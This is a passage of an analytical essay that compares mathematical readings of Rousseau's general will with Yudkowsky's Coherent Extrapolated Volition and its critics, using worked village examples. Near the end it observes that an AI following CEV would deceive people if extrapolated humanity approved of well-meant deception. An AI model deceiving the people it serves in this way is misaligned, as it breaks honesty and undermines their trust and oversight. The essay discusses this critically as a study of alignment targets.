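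Françon's article gives some support to a technical reading of the cancellation passage by showing that a phrase in Rousseau can look like nonsense because readers have forgotten what a word meant. But the mathematics in Book III is simple and doesn't require calculus, and Rousseau uses it to illustrate a point he also makes in words.

### Philonenko's tiny straight lines

Leibniz, one of the two inventors of calculus, used "sum" and "difference" for what later mathematicians called an integral and a differential. In his vocabulary, a "sum of differences" is an integral, the total of infinitely many infinitely small quantities.

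The French philosopher Alexis Philonenko read the passage as calculus in three works published between 1968 and 1986. Dobrescu's *Démocratie arithmétique, démocratie algébrique* (2007) quotes them at length. Philonenko thought Rousseau needed a way to produce the general will from many people. Diderot had defined the general will as an act of pure understanding, in which a person ignores his passions and considers what he and others may demand of one another. This describes how one person should think, but not what a whole people should do.

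Philonenko found the missing operation in calculus, which treats a curve as if it consisted of very many tiny straight lines. A regular hexagon drawn inside a circle of diameter 1 has a perimeter of 3. With 12 sides the perimeter is about 3.106, and with 96 it is about 3.141, close to the circle's own 3.142. For Philonenko, the difference between one citizen and another is like one of these tiny lines. He treats the will of all as a mere sum of wills and the general will as the integral that joins them.

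He also compared the general will to the law of a series. The rule "add 2" connects the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, but it is neither one of the numbers nor their total, 20. Similarly, he thought, the general will is nothing apart from the citizens' wills but is more than their sum.

Philonenko's reading explains Rousseau's lines on factions better than plain addition does. When citizens form parties, a few large differences replace the many tiny ones, and the methods for infinitely small quantities no longer apply, just as a hexagon's six long sides approximate a circle poorly. This explains why the number and size of the differences matter, and why the result gradually becomes less general.

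He explains the cancelling less well. He says that the errors made by treating parts of a curve as straight compensate for one another, but every side of the hexagon is shorter than the arc it replaces, so the errors all have the same sign. Adding more sides shrinks the errors without making them cancel.

Philonenko also quotes the mathematician Lagrange, who meant a different kind of compensation, between errors in a calculation. On the curve y = x², a short straight line from x = 3 to x = 3.01 has a slope of 6.01, while the curve's own slope at x = 3 is 6. Someone calculating the slope this way makes one error by treating the curve as straight, then cancels it with a second error by dropping the 0.01. Both errors are made by one person, and neither corresponds to a citizen's will.

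Calculus does contain a sum in which pluses and minuses destroy one another. Suppose four citizens want a village to spend 1, 2, 4 and 7 on its road, and we add up the differences between neighbours:

(2 − 1) + (4 − 2) + (7 − 4) = 7 − 1 = 6.

The 2 and the 4 each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. Dobrescu points out this pattern in his thesis and notes that only the first and last citizens' numbers do not cancel. This may be the closest any calculation comes to Rousseau's wording, because the pluses and minuses cancel and a sum of differences remains. But the remainder is the distance between the two most extreme citizens. It would still be 6 if the two in the middle changed their minds, and it is hard to see how it could be a common interest.

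Philonenko offered no procedure. He wrote that nothing was harder than conceiving how the general will, understood as an integral, could leave "the steel circle of the universal" and acquire definite content.

### Dobrescu's formula

Dobrescu tried to supply that content in his 2009 article, which the journal reprinted in 2010 because the first printing had left out his proof corrections. He wanted a formula for the general will and a procedure citizens could follow.

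Suppose a village must decide how much of a field to keep as pasture. The citizens' wishes are spread evenly, from one who wants no pasture to one who wants the whole field. Dobrescu would line the citizens up in order along a horizontal axis and mark each one's wish as a height above it. If the line of citizens is 1 unit long and the wishes run from 0 to 1, the points form a straight slope. Dobrescu calls these points the will of all. He allows curves of other shapes but assumes, to keep the example simple, that they either always rise or always fall.

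Two neighbours on the curve differ in two respects. They stand at slightly different places in the line (*dx*), a difference Dobrescu calls purely formal, and they want slightly different things (*dy*), which is the difference that matters. He combines the two as the short sides of a right-angled triangle, so that the whole difference between the neighbours is the long side:

√(dx² + dy²).

Adding up these segments for all the citizens gives the length of the curve, and this length is the general will. In the village it is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.414. In Dobrescu's earlier thesis, the general will was instead the curve itself and the will of all was the broken line beneath it, so the two converged as the number of citizens grew.

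A length does not tell the village how much pasture to keep. To get from one to the other, Dobrescu imagines that all the citizens agree on the average wish. Their wishes would add up to the same total as before, but the curve would be flat and only as long as the horizontal interval. He lets this flat line represent the will of all, and assumes that the general interest exceeds the average wish in the same proportion as the curve exceeds the flat line:

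general interest = mean interest × (length of the curve ÷ length of the interval).

For the village this is 0.5 × 1.414, or 0.707, so it should keep about 71% of the field as pasture.

The formula gives a sensible answer when there is no disagreement. If everybody wants half the field as pasture, the curve is flat and the result is one half. The formula also takes private interests as they are, which was difficult with the jury theorem. But the step from lengths to quantities has no clear justification. A flat line is just as long at a height of 0.2 as at 0.5, so its length doesn't show what the citizens want.

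Nothing cancels in the formula either, because squaring the differences makes a minus add as much to the length as a plus does. Dobrescu's formula therefore keeps the sum of differences but loses the cancelling, which is the reverse of his complaint about the game theorists.

### Measuring the field in acres

The result also depends on the units. Suppose the field covers ten acres, and the village clerk records the wishes in acres instead of as shares of the field. The wishes now run from 0 to 10, with a mean of 5. The curve is √(1² + 10²), or about 10.05, units long, so the general interest is about 50.2 acres of pasture. That equals 5.02 fields, although the village has only one field and no one wished for more than the whole of it.

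The result also depends on the direction of the scale. If the clerk instead records how much of the field each citizen wants to plough, the figures again run evenly from 0 to 1 and the formula again gives 0.707. The village should then plough 71% of the field, which cuts the pasture from 71% to 29% although no citizen has changed his mind.

Dobrescu lets the horizontal interval have any length, and the length chosen also changes the answer. For 1,000 citizens, a natural length is 1,000 units. The curve is then longer than the interval by only about one part in two million, so the general interest is practically 0.5, the average. The general will would be the will of all divided by the number of citizens.

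All this happens because the formula adds a squared distance along a line of people to a squared amount of pasture, and the two have no common unit. Dobrescu could set the units by convention, for example by always measuring wishes from 0 to 1 and making the interval 1 unit long, but the formula could still give more pasture than the whole field. Suppose a tenth of the citizens want no pasture and the rest want the whole field. The mean is 0.9 and the curve, which climbs steeply and then runs flat, is about 2 units long, so the formula gives 1.8 fields.

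Factions cause further trouble under the same convention. Suppose the citizens form two equal camps, one asking for a quarter of the field as pasture and the other for three quarters. Dobrescu says factions replace the curve with a much shorter single line joining the two camps. But if we redraw the whole curve, it runs flat for 0.5, climbs 0.5 and runs flat for 0.5 again, so it is about 1.5 units long. The mean is still 0.5, and the general interest rises from 0.707 to 0.75. This is what the second camp wanted, but it wins only because the clerk counted pasture, and the other camp would have won if he had counted ploughland.

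Dobrescu could fall back on a remark in his thesis that the analogy is, as Philonenko holds, regulative and not constitutive. The analogy would then guide our thinking about the general will without describing a real quantity. Questions about acres would no longer be objections to the picture of the curve, but he could not use the formula to show that his method gives better decisions than voting.

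### The comparison with voting

Dobrescu makes that claim about Condorcet's jury theorem. He supposes that a political question has a right answer and a wrong one, and treats citizens as more competent the closer their views are to the right one. If the wrong answer is 0, the right answer is 1, and the citizens' views are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, their average competence is 0.4. In a large assembly, about 40% then vote for the right answer, and the wrong one wins.

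The formula multiplies the mean of 0.4 by a curve length of about 1.281 and gives 0.512, which is closer to the right answer than the average view. Dobrescu adds that a vote only moves some citizens towards the truth and others away from it, leaving the average unchanged, whereas the formula improves the result for everyone. He concedes that a vote may get closer to the right answer when average competence is above one half. But nobody can know beforehand whether competence is that high, so he concludes that his method is always the better choice.

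The improvement comes from the numbering. A curve can never be shorter than the interval it spans, so the formula never lowers a positive average. That helps only if the right answer has the higher number. If the right answer had been 0, about 60% of the citizens would have voted correctly, but the formula would have raised the village's average from 0.4 to 0.512, farther from the right answer. Someone must already know which answer is right to number them so that the formula helps, whereas a majority vote gives the same result under any numbering.

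### Agreements passed along in threes

Dobrescu expects citizens to reach agreement in steps, not by measuring curves. He takes his procedure from the d'Argenson footnote, in which two interests agree by opposition to a third. The first two citizens agree against a third. The second citizen then takes that agreement to the third, and those two reach a wider one against a fourth. This continues along the line, with increasingly general proposals, until everyone agrees.

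Suppose Anna wants the field for her goats, Bruno wants it for his cows, Clara wants to grow wheat, and David wants to sell the land. Anna and Bruno both oppose growing wheat, so they agree that the field should be for grazing. Bruno takes this to Clara, and because both oppose David's sale, they agree that it should be for farming. Each agreement absorbs an earlier disagreement, which Dobrescu regards as the practical counterpart of adding up the differences along the curve.

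In a simple chain, though, David is an opponent but never joins an agreement, and nobody unites against Anna or Bruno. The villagers could solve this by closing the chain into a ring. Clara and David would have to agree against Anna, perhaps that the field should not belong to one person's animals, and then David and Anna would have to agree against Bruno. They might end with the principle that the field should benefit everyone. This treats all citizens equally, as Rousseau requires, but it does not settle whether to plough.

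Dobrescu admits that the procedure does not match the formula exactly. The formula takes citizens two at a time, while the procedure takes them three at a time, without regard to their places in the line. He thinks the mismatch is worth accepting for a procedure that citizens can actually carry out. In his thesis he had allowed that the two methods might produce different general interests. If they do, the advantage over voting that he claims for the formula does not carry over to the procedure.

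The procedure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Rousseau's chapter. Dobrescu describes it as a "faction" of two that travels along the curve, and its members must talk to each other at every step, although Rousseau wanted no factions and, on a literal reading, no communication. Dobrescu also believes that voting divides people into a few large blocks even without factions, so citizens who want the general will must do something other than vote. But Rousseau complains that factions leave fewer *voters* than there are people, which suggests he expected citizens to vote.

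### Azuma's vectors

A simpler repair uses vectors, quantities that have a direction as well as a size. In *General Will 2.0*, Hiroki Azuma (2014) gives the example of a person walking south at 50 km/h on a surface moving north at 50 km/h. To an onlooker, the person seems to stand still. Two people who weigh 50 kg each always weigh 100 kg together, because weight has no direction. Azuma's chapter on Rousseau first appeared in a Japanese magazine in January 2010.

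He proposes that the particular wills are vectors. The will of all adds up only their sizes, while the general will also takes their directions into account. If one citizen wants more money for the elderly and another wants it for the young, the will of all includes both demands and public spending rises sharply. In the general will, the two demands cancel to the extent that they conflict.

Anna, Bruno and Clara's earlier scores for four measures show how this works. The scores have only two directions, for and against, so adding their sizes means ignoring the minus signs.

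| Measure | Scores | Will of all (sizes only) | General will (with directions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 9 |
| A road | 9, −4, −5 | 18 | 0 |
| A tax exemption for Bruno | −3, 10, −3 | 16 | 4 |
| A school | 8, 7, −1 | 16 | 14 |

Azuma thereby solves the problem with plain addition. The two wills now differ, often by a lot, and the difference between them is the amount that cancels. They coincide for the well because nobody opposes it. Azuma's reading requires no mathematics beyond what Rousseau knew, although mathematicians did not develop the concept of a vector until the nineteenth century.

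However, Azuma gets this result by redefining the will of all. His general will is the same total that plain addition produced, so it still favours Bruno's tax exemption and takes no account of factions. Rousseau also never hints that the will of all leaves out the directions of the particular wills.

Azuma presents his reading as an amateur's idea and says that Rousseau had no clear formula for the general will. He also draws the broader conclusion that Rousseau believed the general will could be computed, citing the ratios in Book III. But those ratios determine the strength of a government. Rousseau enters the sovereign as the number 10,000 and does not calculate what it wills.

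Azuma hopes that information technology can do what Rousseau could not. Roth and Schäfer's *Rousseau meets Azuma* is a fictional dialogue in which an old man questions Azuma about a plan to extract the general will from the traces people leave online. The old man objects that a citizen's commitment to a shared life is different from a "like" on Facebook, and that averaging such data could smooth away the differences Rousseau wanted to keep. He adds that people write the software and decide what it shows. Anyone using Azuma's method would have to decide which wishes count as opposites, and by how much, before any of them could cancel, just as the village clerk had to choose between acres and shares of the field, or between pasture and ploughland.

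## Yudkowsky's rule for keeping what coheres, 2004 to 2026

Azuma would compute a general will from the wishes people already express. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, thought that an AI acting on such wishes could harm the people who held them, because people often ask for things they would reject if they understood them better. He proposed that a superintelligent AI first predict what people would want under better conditions, and then act where those improved wishes agree. The paper, published by the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), has about a page on how to merge the improved wishes and gives no formula.

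### What Fred would want

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision* and says that his *volition* is for box B, because Fred would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. *Extrapolation* is predicting what a person would want under improved conditions.

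For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky sets four conditions. The AI should predict what people would want if they had more knowledge, could think faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together. The third condition can remove a wish. In another of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. An AI that could examine Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred of Steve and that he hopes one day to hate nobody, so the killing is not part of his volition. The fourth condition requires the AI to extrapolate people together, because they influence one another as they grow.

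### Spread, muddle and distance

Extrapolation will often give an unclear result. Yudkowsky describes three ways this can happen, using terms he calls ad hoc and expects to replace.

*Spread* is unpredictability. Fred's volition about a banana shows spread if an AI can predict only that he has a 30% chance of wanting one tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred's volition is muddled if he would not want the banana once he had it, but would complain if he didn't get it. A muddled volition need not show any spread, because the AI might predict with certainty that Fred will complain either way.

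*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as he is now. Fred would readily agree with a short-distance volition once he heard the explanation, as he would about box B. He would need a long education before agreeing with a medium-distance one, such as sparing Steve. He would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

When spread and muddle are too great, the AI must not guess. Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or to shut down in an orderly way.

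### When wishes cohere

*Coherence* is strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that are clear on the matter, unless strong disagreement counters it. It rises as more people agree, and as they feel more strongly or hold more settled views. It falls as more people disagree, but by less if their opposition is muddled. Yudkowsky adds that it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

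How much coherence the AI needs depends on what it would do. It needs little agreement to prevent a narrow range of outcomes, since that leaves most futures open, but a great deal to steer humanity into a narrow range, since that closes most of them. Where humanity could still develop in several directions, the AI keeps those options open and waits for people to decide.

### 60% against 10%

Coherence is therefore not a majority vote. Yudkowsky writes that if 60% of humanity mildly favoured something in a muddled way, the 10% who clearly and strongly opposed it might be enough to counter them. He calls the variables quantitative but never says how to combine them. A simple formula, which is only an illustration and not his, would be

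coherence = clear support − k × clear opposition.

Clear support is the number of supporters multiplied by the strength and the clarity of their wish, both measured from 0 to 1. Clear opposition is calculated the same way. The multiplier k, here 2, is greater than 1 so that opposition counts for more than support. The AI acts only if coherence reaches a threshold, say 5 to prevent something and 40 to steer towards something.

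In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 60 favour a measure with a strength of 0.3 and a clarity of 0.5, which gives 60 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9. Ten oppose it with a strength of 0.8 and full clarity, which gives 10 × 0.8 × 1 = 8. The other 30 have no view. The measure wins by 60 to 10 on a headcount, and by 9 to 8 if the weighted totals for and against count equally. With k at 2, its coherence is 9 − 2 × 8 = −7, so the AI does nothing.

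| Wishes of 100 people | Clear support | Clear opposition | Coherence | Enough to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mildly and unclearly for, 10 strongly and clearly against | 9 | 8 | −7 | No |
| The same people consider the opposite measure | 8 | 9 | −10 | No |
| The 60 become clear but still care only mildly | 18 | 8 | 2 | No |
| 30 strongly and clearly for, nobody against | 24 | 0 | 24 | To prevent, not to steer |
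| 95 strongly and clearly for, 5 strongly and clearly against | 76 | 4 | 68 | Yes |

The first two rows show that when k is above 1, the ten can block what the sixty want but cannot get what they want themselves, so a measure and its opposite can both fail.

Yudkowsky also wants distance to weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". In his example, our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% probability of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. In the formula, a full-strength wish held by all 100 people with a clarity of 0.8 scores 80. If distance cuts a wish for more cheesecake to a tenth, its score of 8 is too low for the AI to promote cheesecake, but if distance only halves a wish against destroying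 it, the score of 40 is far more than the AI needs to protect it.

### Provisional rules

Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules two days after first writing them, and said so in the same paper. He had confused describing a world that people might like to live in, with CEV running in the background, and designing an *initial dynamic*, the process the AI starts with, which is meant to find out what process humanity would rather have. He now thought the rules about coherence and influence served the first purpose. They could appear in the initial dynamic only if they did not make that dynamic too hard to replace.

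The formula can block its own replacement. Suppose 70 of the 100 people would, after extrapolation, want a better way of merging wishes and 20 would oppose the change, with both groups clear and at a strength of 0.8. Coherence is 56 − 2 × 16 = 24, below the threshold of 40, so the AI keeps the old rule because it uses that rule to decide whether to replace it. Yudkowsky was willing to require compromise when people make rules, but not when they make rules about rules. He thought a sufficiently strong win might have to rewrite the initial dynamic completely.

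The paper therefore has no settled way to merge volitions. Yudkowsky later says that a majority vote of extrapolated volitions would have to decide how the AI judges wisdom and kindness, although he earlier denies that coherence is simply a majority vote. He is more definite about starting with a collective process instead of granting each person's wishes separately, because humanity could use a collective process to choose an individual one, but separate individual wills would have no way to redesign the rules between them.

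### Pizza toppings and juice

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a 2016 entry on an explanatory website, gives Yudkowsky's later account. The AI would do what existing people would want if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would want the same things. For example, if nearly everyone agreed that they didn't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagreed about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

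Sometimes leaving people alone is not an option. If two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, Arbital recommends a safe juice that both like. If there isn't one, it recommends looking for a juice that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and flipping a coin or doing something similar to decide who wins. The coin flip fairly settles what their wishes leave open, as it could settle a tied vote among Runciman and Sen's drivers, but it doesn't show that they agree.

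The later account keeps the idea that a few strong wishes can outweigh many weak ones. According to Arbital, vegans should not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because few other people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence. Even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent the harm. The entry explains this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *parliamentary model*, in which delegates have limited influence and can use more of it on the decisions they care about most.

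### How one per cent could take everything

Bostrom had proposed his parliament in 2009 for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has delegates, who bargain as if a random draw would settle the vote, although no draw takes place. When the delegates represent people instead, each person has in effect a small chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails, which is called the *random-dictator baseline*.

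In a note added to the entry in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a potentially fatal flaw in it. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. For the other 99%, a good future is worth 1, having nothing is worth 0 and hell is worth −100. If bargaining fails, they can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

Everyone else would do slightly better by giving the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise not to hurt anyone. This baseline gives power to people who want to harm others, because inflicting harm takes far fewer resources than providing an equal amount of good.

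Cederborg (2023) showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the deal could be even worse. A clever AI could probably devise a punishment much worse than this hell, perhaps worth −10,000 to its victims. The expected value of failed bargaining is then 0.99 − 100 = −99.01. The majority would do better to accept a guaranteed punishment worth −99, almost as bad as the original hell. The fanatics would accept too, if they preferred a guaranteed lesser punishment to a small chance of the greatest one.

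Yudkowsky accepts this as more than enough reason to abandon the random-dictator baseline. The flaw does not affect the earlier formula, which involves no bargaining. If one person clearly wished for hell and 99 clearly objected, the wish would score 1 − 2 × 99 = −197.

### Other ways to merge wills

Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, found faults in several alternatives. One alternative is to choose any option that beats every other in a straight vote. If 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer, an AI following this rule makes the 49% suffer. In ordinary politics, a majority that cared so little would not risk a civil war over it, but a powerful AI could remove that risk.

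Another alternative is to rescale everyone's preferences so that each person's scores vary by the same amount, then add them up. This gives enormous power to Cederborg's Bob, who values one option and regards all the rest as equally bad. Suppose there are a million options, and Bob scores his favourite 1 and the others 0. His scores vary so little that rescaling multiplies them by about 1,000. A more ordinary person, who gives half the options 1 and half 0, has her scores multiplied by only 2. Bob can therefore outweigh about 500 people who score his favourite 0 and another option 1. The options include every possible design for a successor AI, so there could be enough of them for Bob to outvote billions.

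Allowing only Pareto improvements would stop both Bob and the cruel majority. But Cederborg points out that no option would pass this test, because among billions of people, anything the AI does will make somebody worse off, and so will doing nothing.

He concludes that the fault lies in building any AI to do what a group wants, because one member, Steve, has no real influence over which wishes about him the AI adopts. Cederborg had suggested ignoring wishes about Steve unless they show concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI considering them. This would remove the fanatics' threat, but it requires a way to decide whom a wish is about, which is not always obvious. For example, a wish to stop Steve from robbing his neighbours is about both him and the neighbours.

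Raising k in the illustrative formula would protect minorities more simply. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20% from the process. If everyone is clear and feels as strongly as possible, coherence with k at 2 is 80 − 40 = 40, just enough for the AI to act. With k at 5 it is 80 − 100 = −20, so the AI would not act and the minority would be safe. But any determined 20% could then also block a measure that would end their own privileges, because the formula doesn't take into account what people wish for.

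Yudkowsky refused to solve this by writing a list of rights into the initial dynamic, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. He preferred a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the outcome and could only approve or reject it. Arbital proposes a different check, a yes-or-no vote by the extrapolated wills of those who contributed to the project. If they reject the result, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's wills that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to.

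All these rules also require deciding whose wills to merge. The Arbital entry includes everyone now alive, partly because this is a simple choice that people might agree on in advance. A critic commenting on the entry replies that others could argue as plausibly for weighting people by their present influence, or for including everyone who has ever lived. Giving every living person an equal share would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose co-operation the project needs.

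Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent aggregated volition*, tried to turn the merging step into a computation. He proposed an algorithm that searches for a compact, logically consistent set of goals based on people's actual volitions instead of extrapolated ones. This avoids the hardest prediction in CEV, but it also gives up the extrapolation that got Fred his diamond.

AI developers already merge people's judgments when they train language models, though without extrapolating them. People compare pairs of answers, and training turns their choices into a single score for the model to maximise. Halpern (2026) explains in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method treats disagreement as noise around a shared right answer, much as Condorcet's theorem does. In CEV, some disagreement would disappear once people knew more, but any that remained would be a reason for the AI not to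 act.

### Would extrapolated wills converge?

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect agreement. Better knowledge would settle factual disputes, clearer thinking would correct poor reasoning, and people would drop impulses they did not want. He also thought goodwill had an advantage over hatred. Hostile groups wish each other harm, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so "their wishes add up instead of cancelling out", a phrase close to Rousseau's.

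Suppose Anna and Bruno hate each other, while Clara and David wish everyone well. Anna, Clara and David want Anna to flourish, and only Bruno wants her to suffer. If they all feel equally strongly and opposition counts double, her flourishing scores 3 − 2 × 1 = 1 and her suffering scores 1 − 2 × 3 = −5. Bruno's scores are the same. Without Clara and David, Anna's flourishing would score 1 − 2 = −1, so the result depends on how many people resemble Gandhi after extrapolation.

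In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) doubted that the wills would converge at all, because a prediction of humanity's future is a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and there may be no single collective volition that fits them all. The 2004 paper has an answer, because CEV needs only some conclusions to hold across most of the range. For example, the AI might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on something, without being able to predict what any one of them would want.

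Hibbard's other point is harder to answer. If the AI finds too little agreement and shuts down, people are safe from that AI, but somebody else can still build a superintelligence on a different plan.

Extrapolation could even create disagreement. Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, observed that a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours similarly. They differ more about elections, and most of all about how to redesign the universe. Making them more like the people they wish they were would give more weight to these distant ideals. He suggested first finding what people agree on and then extrapolating.

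This order can miss agreement that people would reach if they knew more. If Anna and Bruno want the same diamond but Anna guesses box A and Bruno guesses box B, they have no agreed choice of box to extrapolate, although both would choose B if they knew more. In one reply to Armstrong, the writer, apparently Yudkowsky, proposed that the AI should work out what people would choose if they expected the same consequences as the AI does. Their distant ideals would then count mostly to the extent that they affected choices in concrete situations, imagined as if from the inside. The writer admitted that he had not formulated the issue when he proposed CEV and was still unsure how to balance people's stated ideals against their urges.

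By 2026, critics were also questioning whether extrapolation would give a definite answer for one person. In the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), one participant gave the example of someone who dislikes beer. He has no reason to learn to like it, but might be glad afterwards if he did. Both outcomes are stable, and which one he reaches depends on his history. Another participant replied that such differences remain only because people don't reconsider what they learned earlier in light of what they learn later. That may be right about mistaken beliefs, but is less convincing about tastes.

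That essay responded to *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026), which argued that most people's extrapolated wills, including those of ruthless leaders, would produce a world full of flourishing beings. Habryka allowed that people might still diverge radically. Several commenters thought he underestimated cruelty. One suggested that a zealot who had come to see hell as part of a just world might go on wanting it after learning that there was no God. If so, knowing more would not remove the disagreement.

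*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea of a shared human core beneath different moralities, and with it the main reason to expect far-reaching agreement. Yudkowsky's position does not require that much agreement. In a statement quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he says "coherent" means that the AI should act on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition, not that the whole volition must be coherent. Divergence therefore limits what CEV can do but does not refute it. Arbital adds that if an extrapolation found no agreement even about avoiding destruction by a paperclip-making AI, the programmers should suspect their extrapolation method.

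That reply could let programmers keep changing the method until they got the agreement they expected. Yudkowsky would allow only a small search that varied how far the AI extrapolated and tried two orders of evaluation. If neither order worked, the AI should conclude that humanity did not want anything coherent. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

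Some recent proposals do not rely on convergence. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and it plans for many AI systems and people pursuing different goals. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV cannot determine what is right until someone solves the whole problem of extrapolation. It proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which almost any set of goals needs. CEV already assumes accuracy and competence, since it is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But it does not guarantee honesty, because an AI following CEV would deceive people if extrapolated humanity approved of some well-meant deception.

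## Whether the two operations are the same

Rousseau scholars and writers on CEV seldom refer to one another. At least one commenter on an online forum has called Rousseau's sovereignty the coherent extrapolated volition of humanity, but did not compare the two procedures. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, asks what AI does to the general will and does not cite Yudkowsky. He treats AI mainly as a threat, because a few large companies control the systems through which people now debate, and he wants citizens to take part in choices about AI.

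*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) comes closer to the question. It treats Rousseau's gap between the sum of the wills and the general will as a problem of aggregating preferences, and warns that majority rule may not give a group a coherent way to update its view of the world. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) likens the repeated reflection in CEV to Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Reflective equilibrium describes how one person might reflect, but not how to combine the results for many people.

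*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) starts from Thomas Hobbes's definition of the will as the last desire before an action. It mentions an argument that the will of humanity should include only some of people's judgments, such as coherent ones or the results of collective deliberation. Rousseau's cancelling and Yudkowsky's coherence are both ways of making such a selection. To find out whether they select the same wishes, one has to apply both, as the original texts describe them, to the same case.

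### The village's four measures

Anna, Bruno and Clara's scores provide such a case. The illustrative coherence formula takes the support for a measure and subtracts k times the opposition. Suppose that k is 2, that the AI acts when a measure scores at least 8, and that all the villagers' wishes are completely clear and extrapolation doesn't change them.

| Measure | Scores | Plain sum | Coherence | Does the AI act? |
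|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 9 − 2 × 0 = 9 | Yes |
| A road | 9, −4, −5 | 0 | 9 − 2 × 9 = −9 | No |
| A tax exemption for Bruno | −3, 10, −3 | 4 | 10 − 2 × 6 = −2 | No |
| A school | 8, 7, −1 | 14 | 15 − 2 × 1 = 13 | Yes |

The coherence formula selects the well and the school, as a majority vote did. Plain addition selected those two and Bruno's exemption, and discarding whatever anyone opposes left only the well.

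Addition and discarding are both extreme cases of the formula. With k at 1 and a very low threshold, the formula is plain addition. As k grows, a single objection counts for more, until nothing that anyone opposes can pass. At k = 8, for example, Clara's mild objection lowers the school's score to 15 − 8 = 7, just below the threshold.

Factions also affect the result, as Rousseau said they would. If Bruno and Clara pool their scores, they favour the exemption by 7, and its coherence rises from −2 to 7 − 2 × 3 = 1. If all three pool their scores, it rises to 4, the plain sum. Pooling hides the objections inside a group, so it can raise a measure's score but never lower it. In CEV, though, the AI would examine each person's wishes separately, so agreeing to vote together would not hide anyone's objections.

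The exemption fails under the formula only because Bruno's neighbours lose too much by it. If Anna and Clara each lost a quarter of a point, the exemption would score 10 − 2 × 0.5 = 9, the same as the well, and the AI would grant it. Rousseau would still refuse it. He says in Book II that a law may create privileges but cannot give them to anyone by name. Yudkowsky sets no such condition on what people may coherently want.

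### The wishes each procedure starts from

Rousseau subtracts from the wills people have, whereas CEV merges wills that an AI predicts they would have. The two ideas do overlap a little. Rousseau says that people always want their own good but do not always see it, like Yudkowsky's Fred, who wants the diamond but asks for the wrong box. Rousseau also wants his citizens to know enough about what they are deciding, much as Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they knew more. But Rousseau's citizens have to learn the facts themselves before they vote, while Fred's volition is for box B even if he never finds out where the diamond is.

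Rousseau's cancellation passage has no equivalent of Yudkowsky's condition that people be more the people they wished they were. If a man resents having to contribute to the common cause, Rousseau's subtraction includes that resentment. An AI following CEV might leave it out if the man would rather be generous.

The two men also treat other people's influence differently. Yudkowsky says the AI should not extrapolate the person someone would become by deciding everything "alone in a padded cell". He wants the prediction to include the social influences that make people kinder. On a literal reading, Rousseau's citizens come closest to the general will when they do not communicate with one another.

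These differences can matter more than the merging rule. Suppose Bruno is too ill to pay the tax, but Anna and Clara don't know this. If they knew, and were as generous as they would like to be, each might give his exemption a score of 1 instead of −3. Its coherence would then rise from −2 to 12, and the exemption would pass even if any one villager could block it. Under the villagers' present wills, its sum would still be 4, with two of the three opposed.

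### How much opposition counts

In the cancellation passage, a plus and a minus of the same size cancel each other out, whereas in CEV opposition counts for more than support. This difference nearly disappears in Book IV, where Rousseau discusses how large a majority a decision needs.

If everyone feels equally strongly and any score of 0 or more is enough, setting k at 2 requires two supporters for each opponent, or a two-thirds majority. Setting k at 3 requires a three-quarters majority. Rousseau says that a state may set the required majority anywhere between a tie and unanimity, according to its condition and needs. He therefore allows opposition to count for more than support, although he never connects this with the pluses and minuses.

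Both men also vary the requirement from one decision to another. Yudkowsky raises it when the AI would narrow people's future more, and Rousseau raises it when the question is graver. But Rousseau lowers it for urgent business, to a margin of one vote when the assembly must decide at once. If 501 citizens out of 1,000 wanted to order everyone to leave the village tonight, Rousseau's rule for urgent business would allow it. With k at 2, the order would score 501 − 2 × 499 = −497.

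### What happens to contested matters

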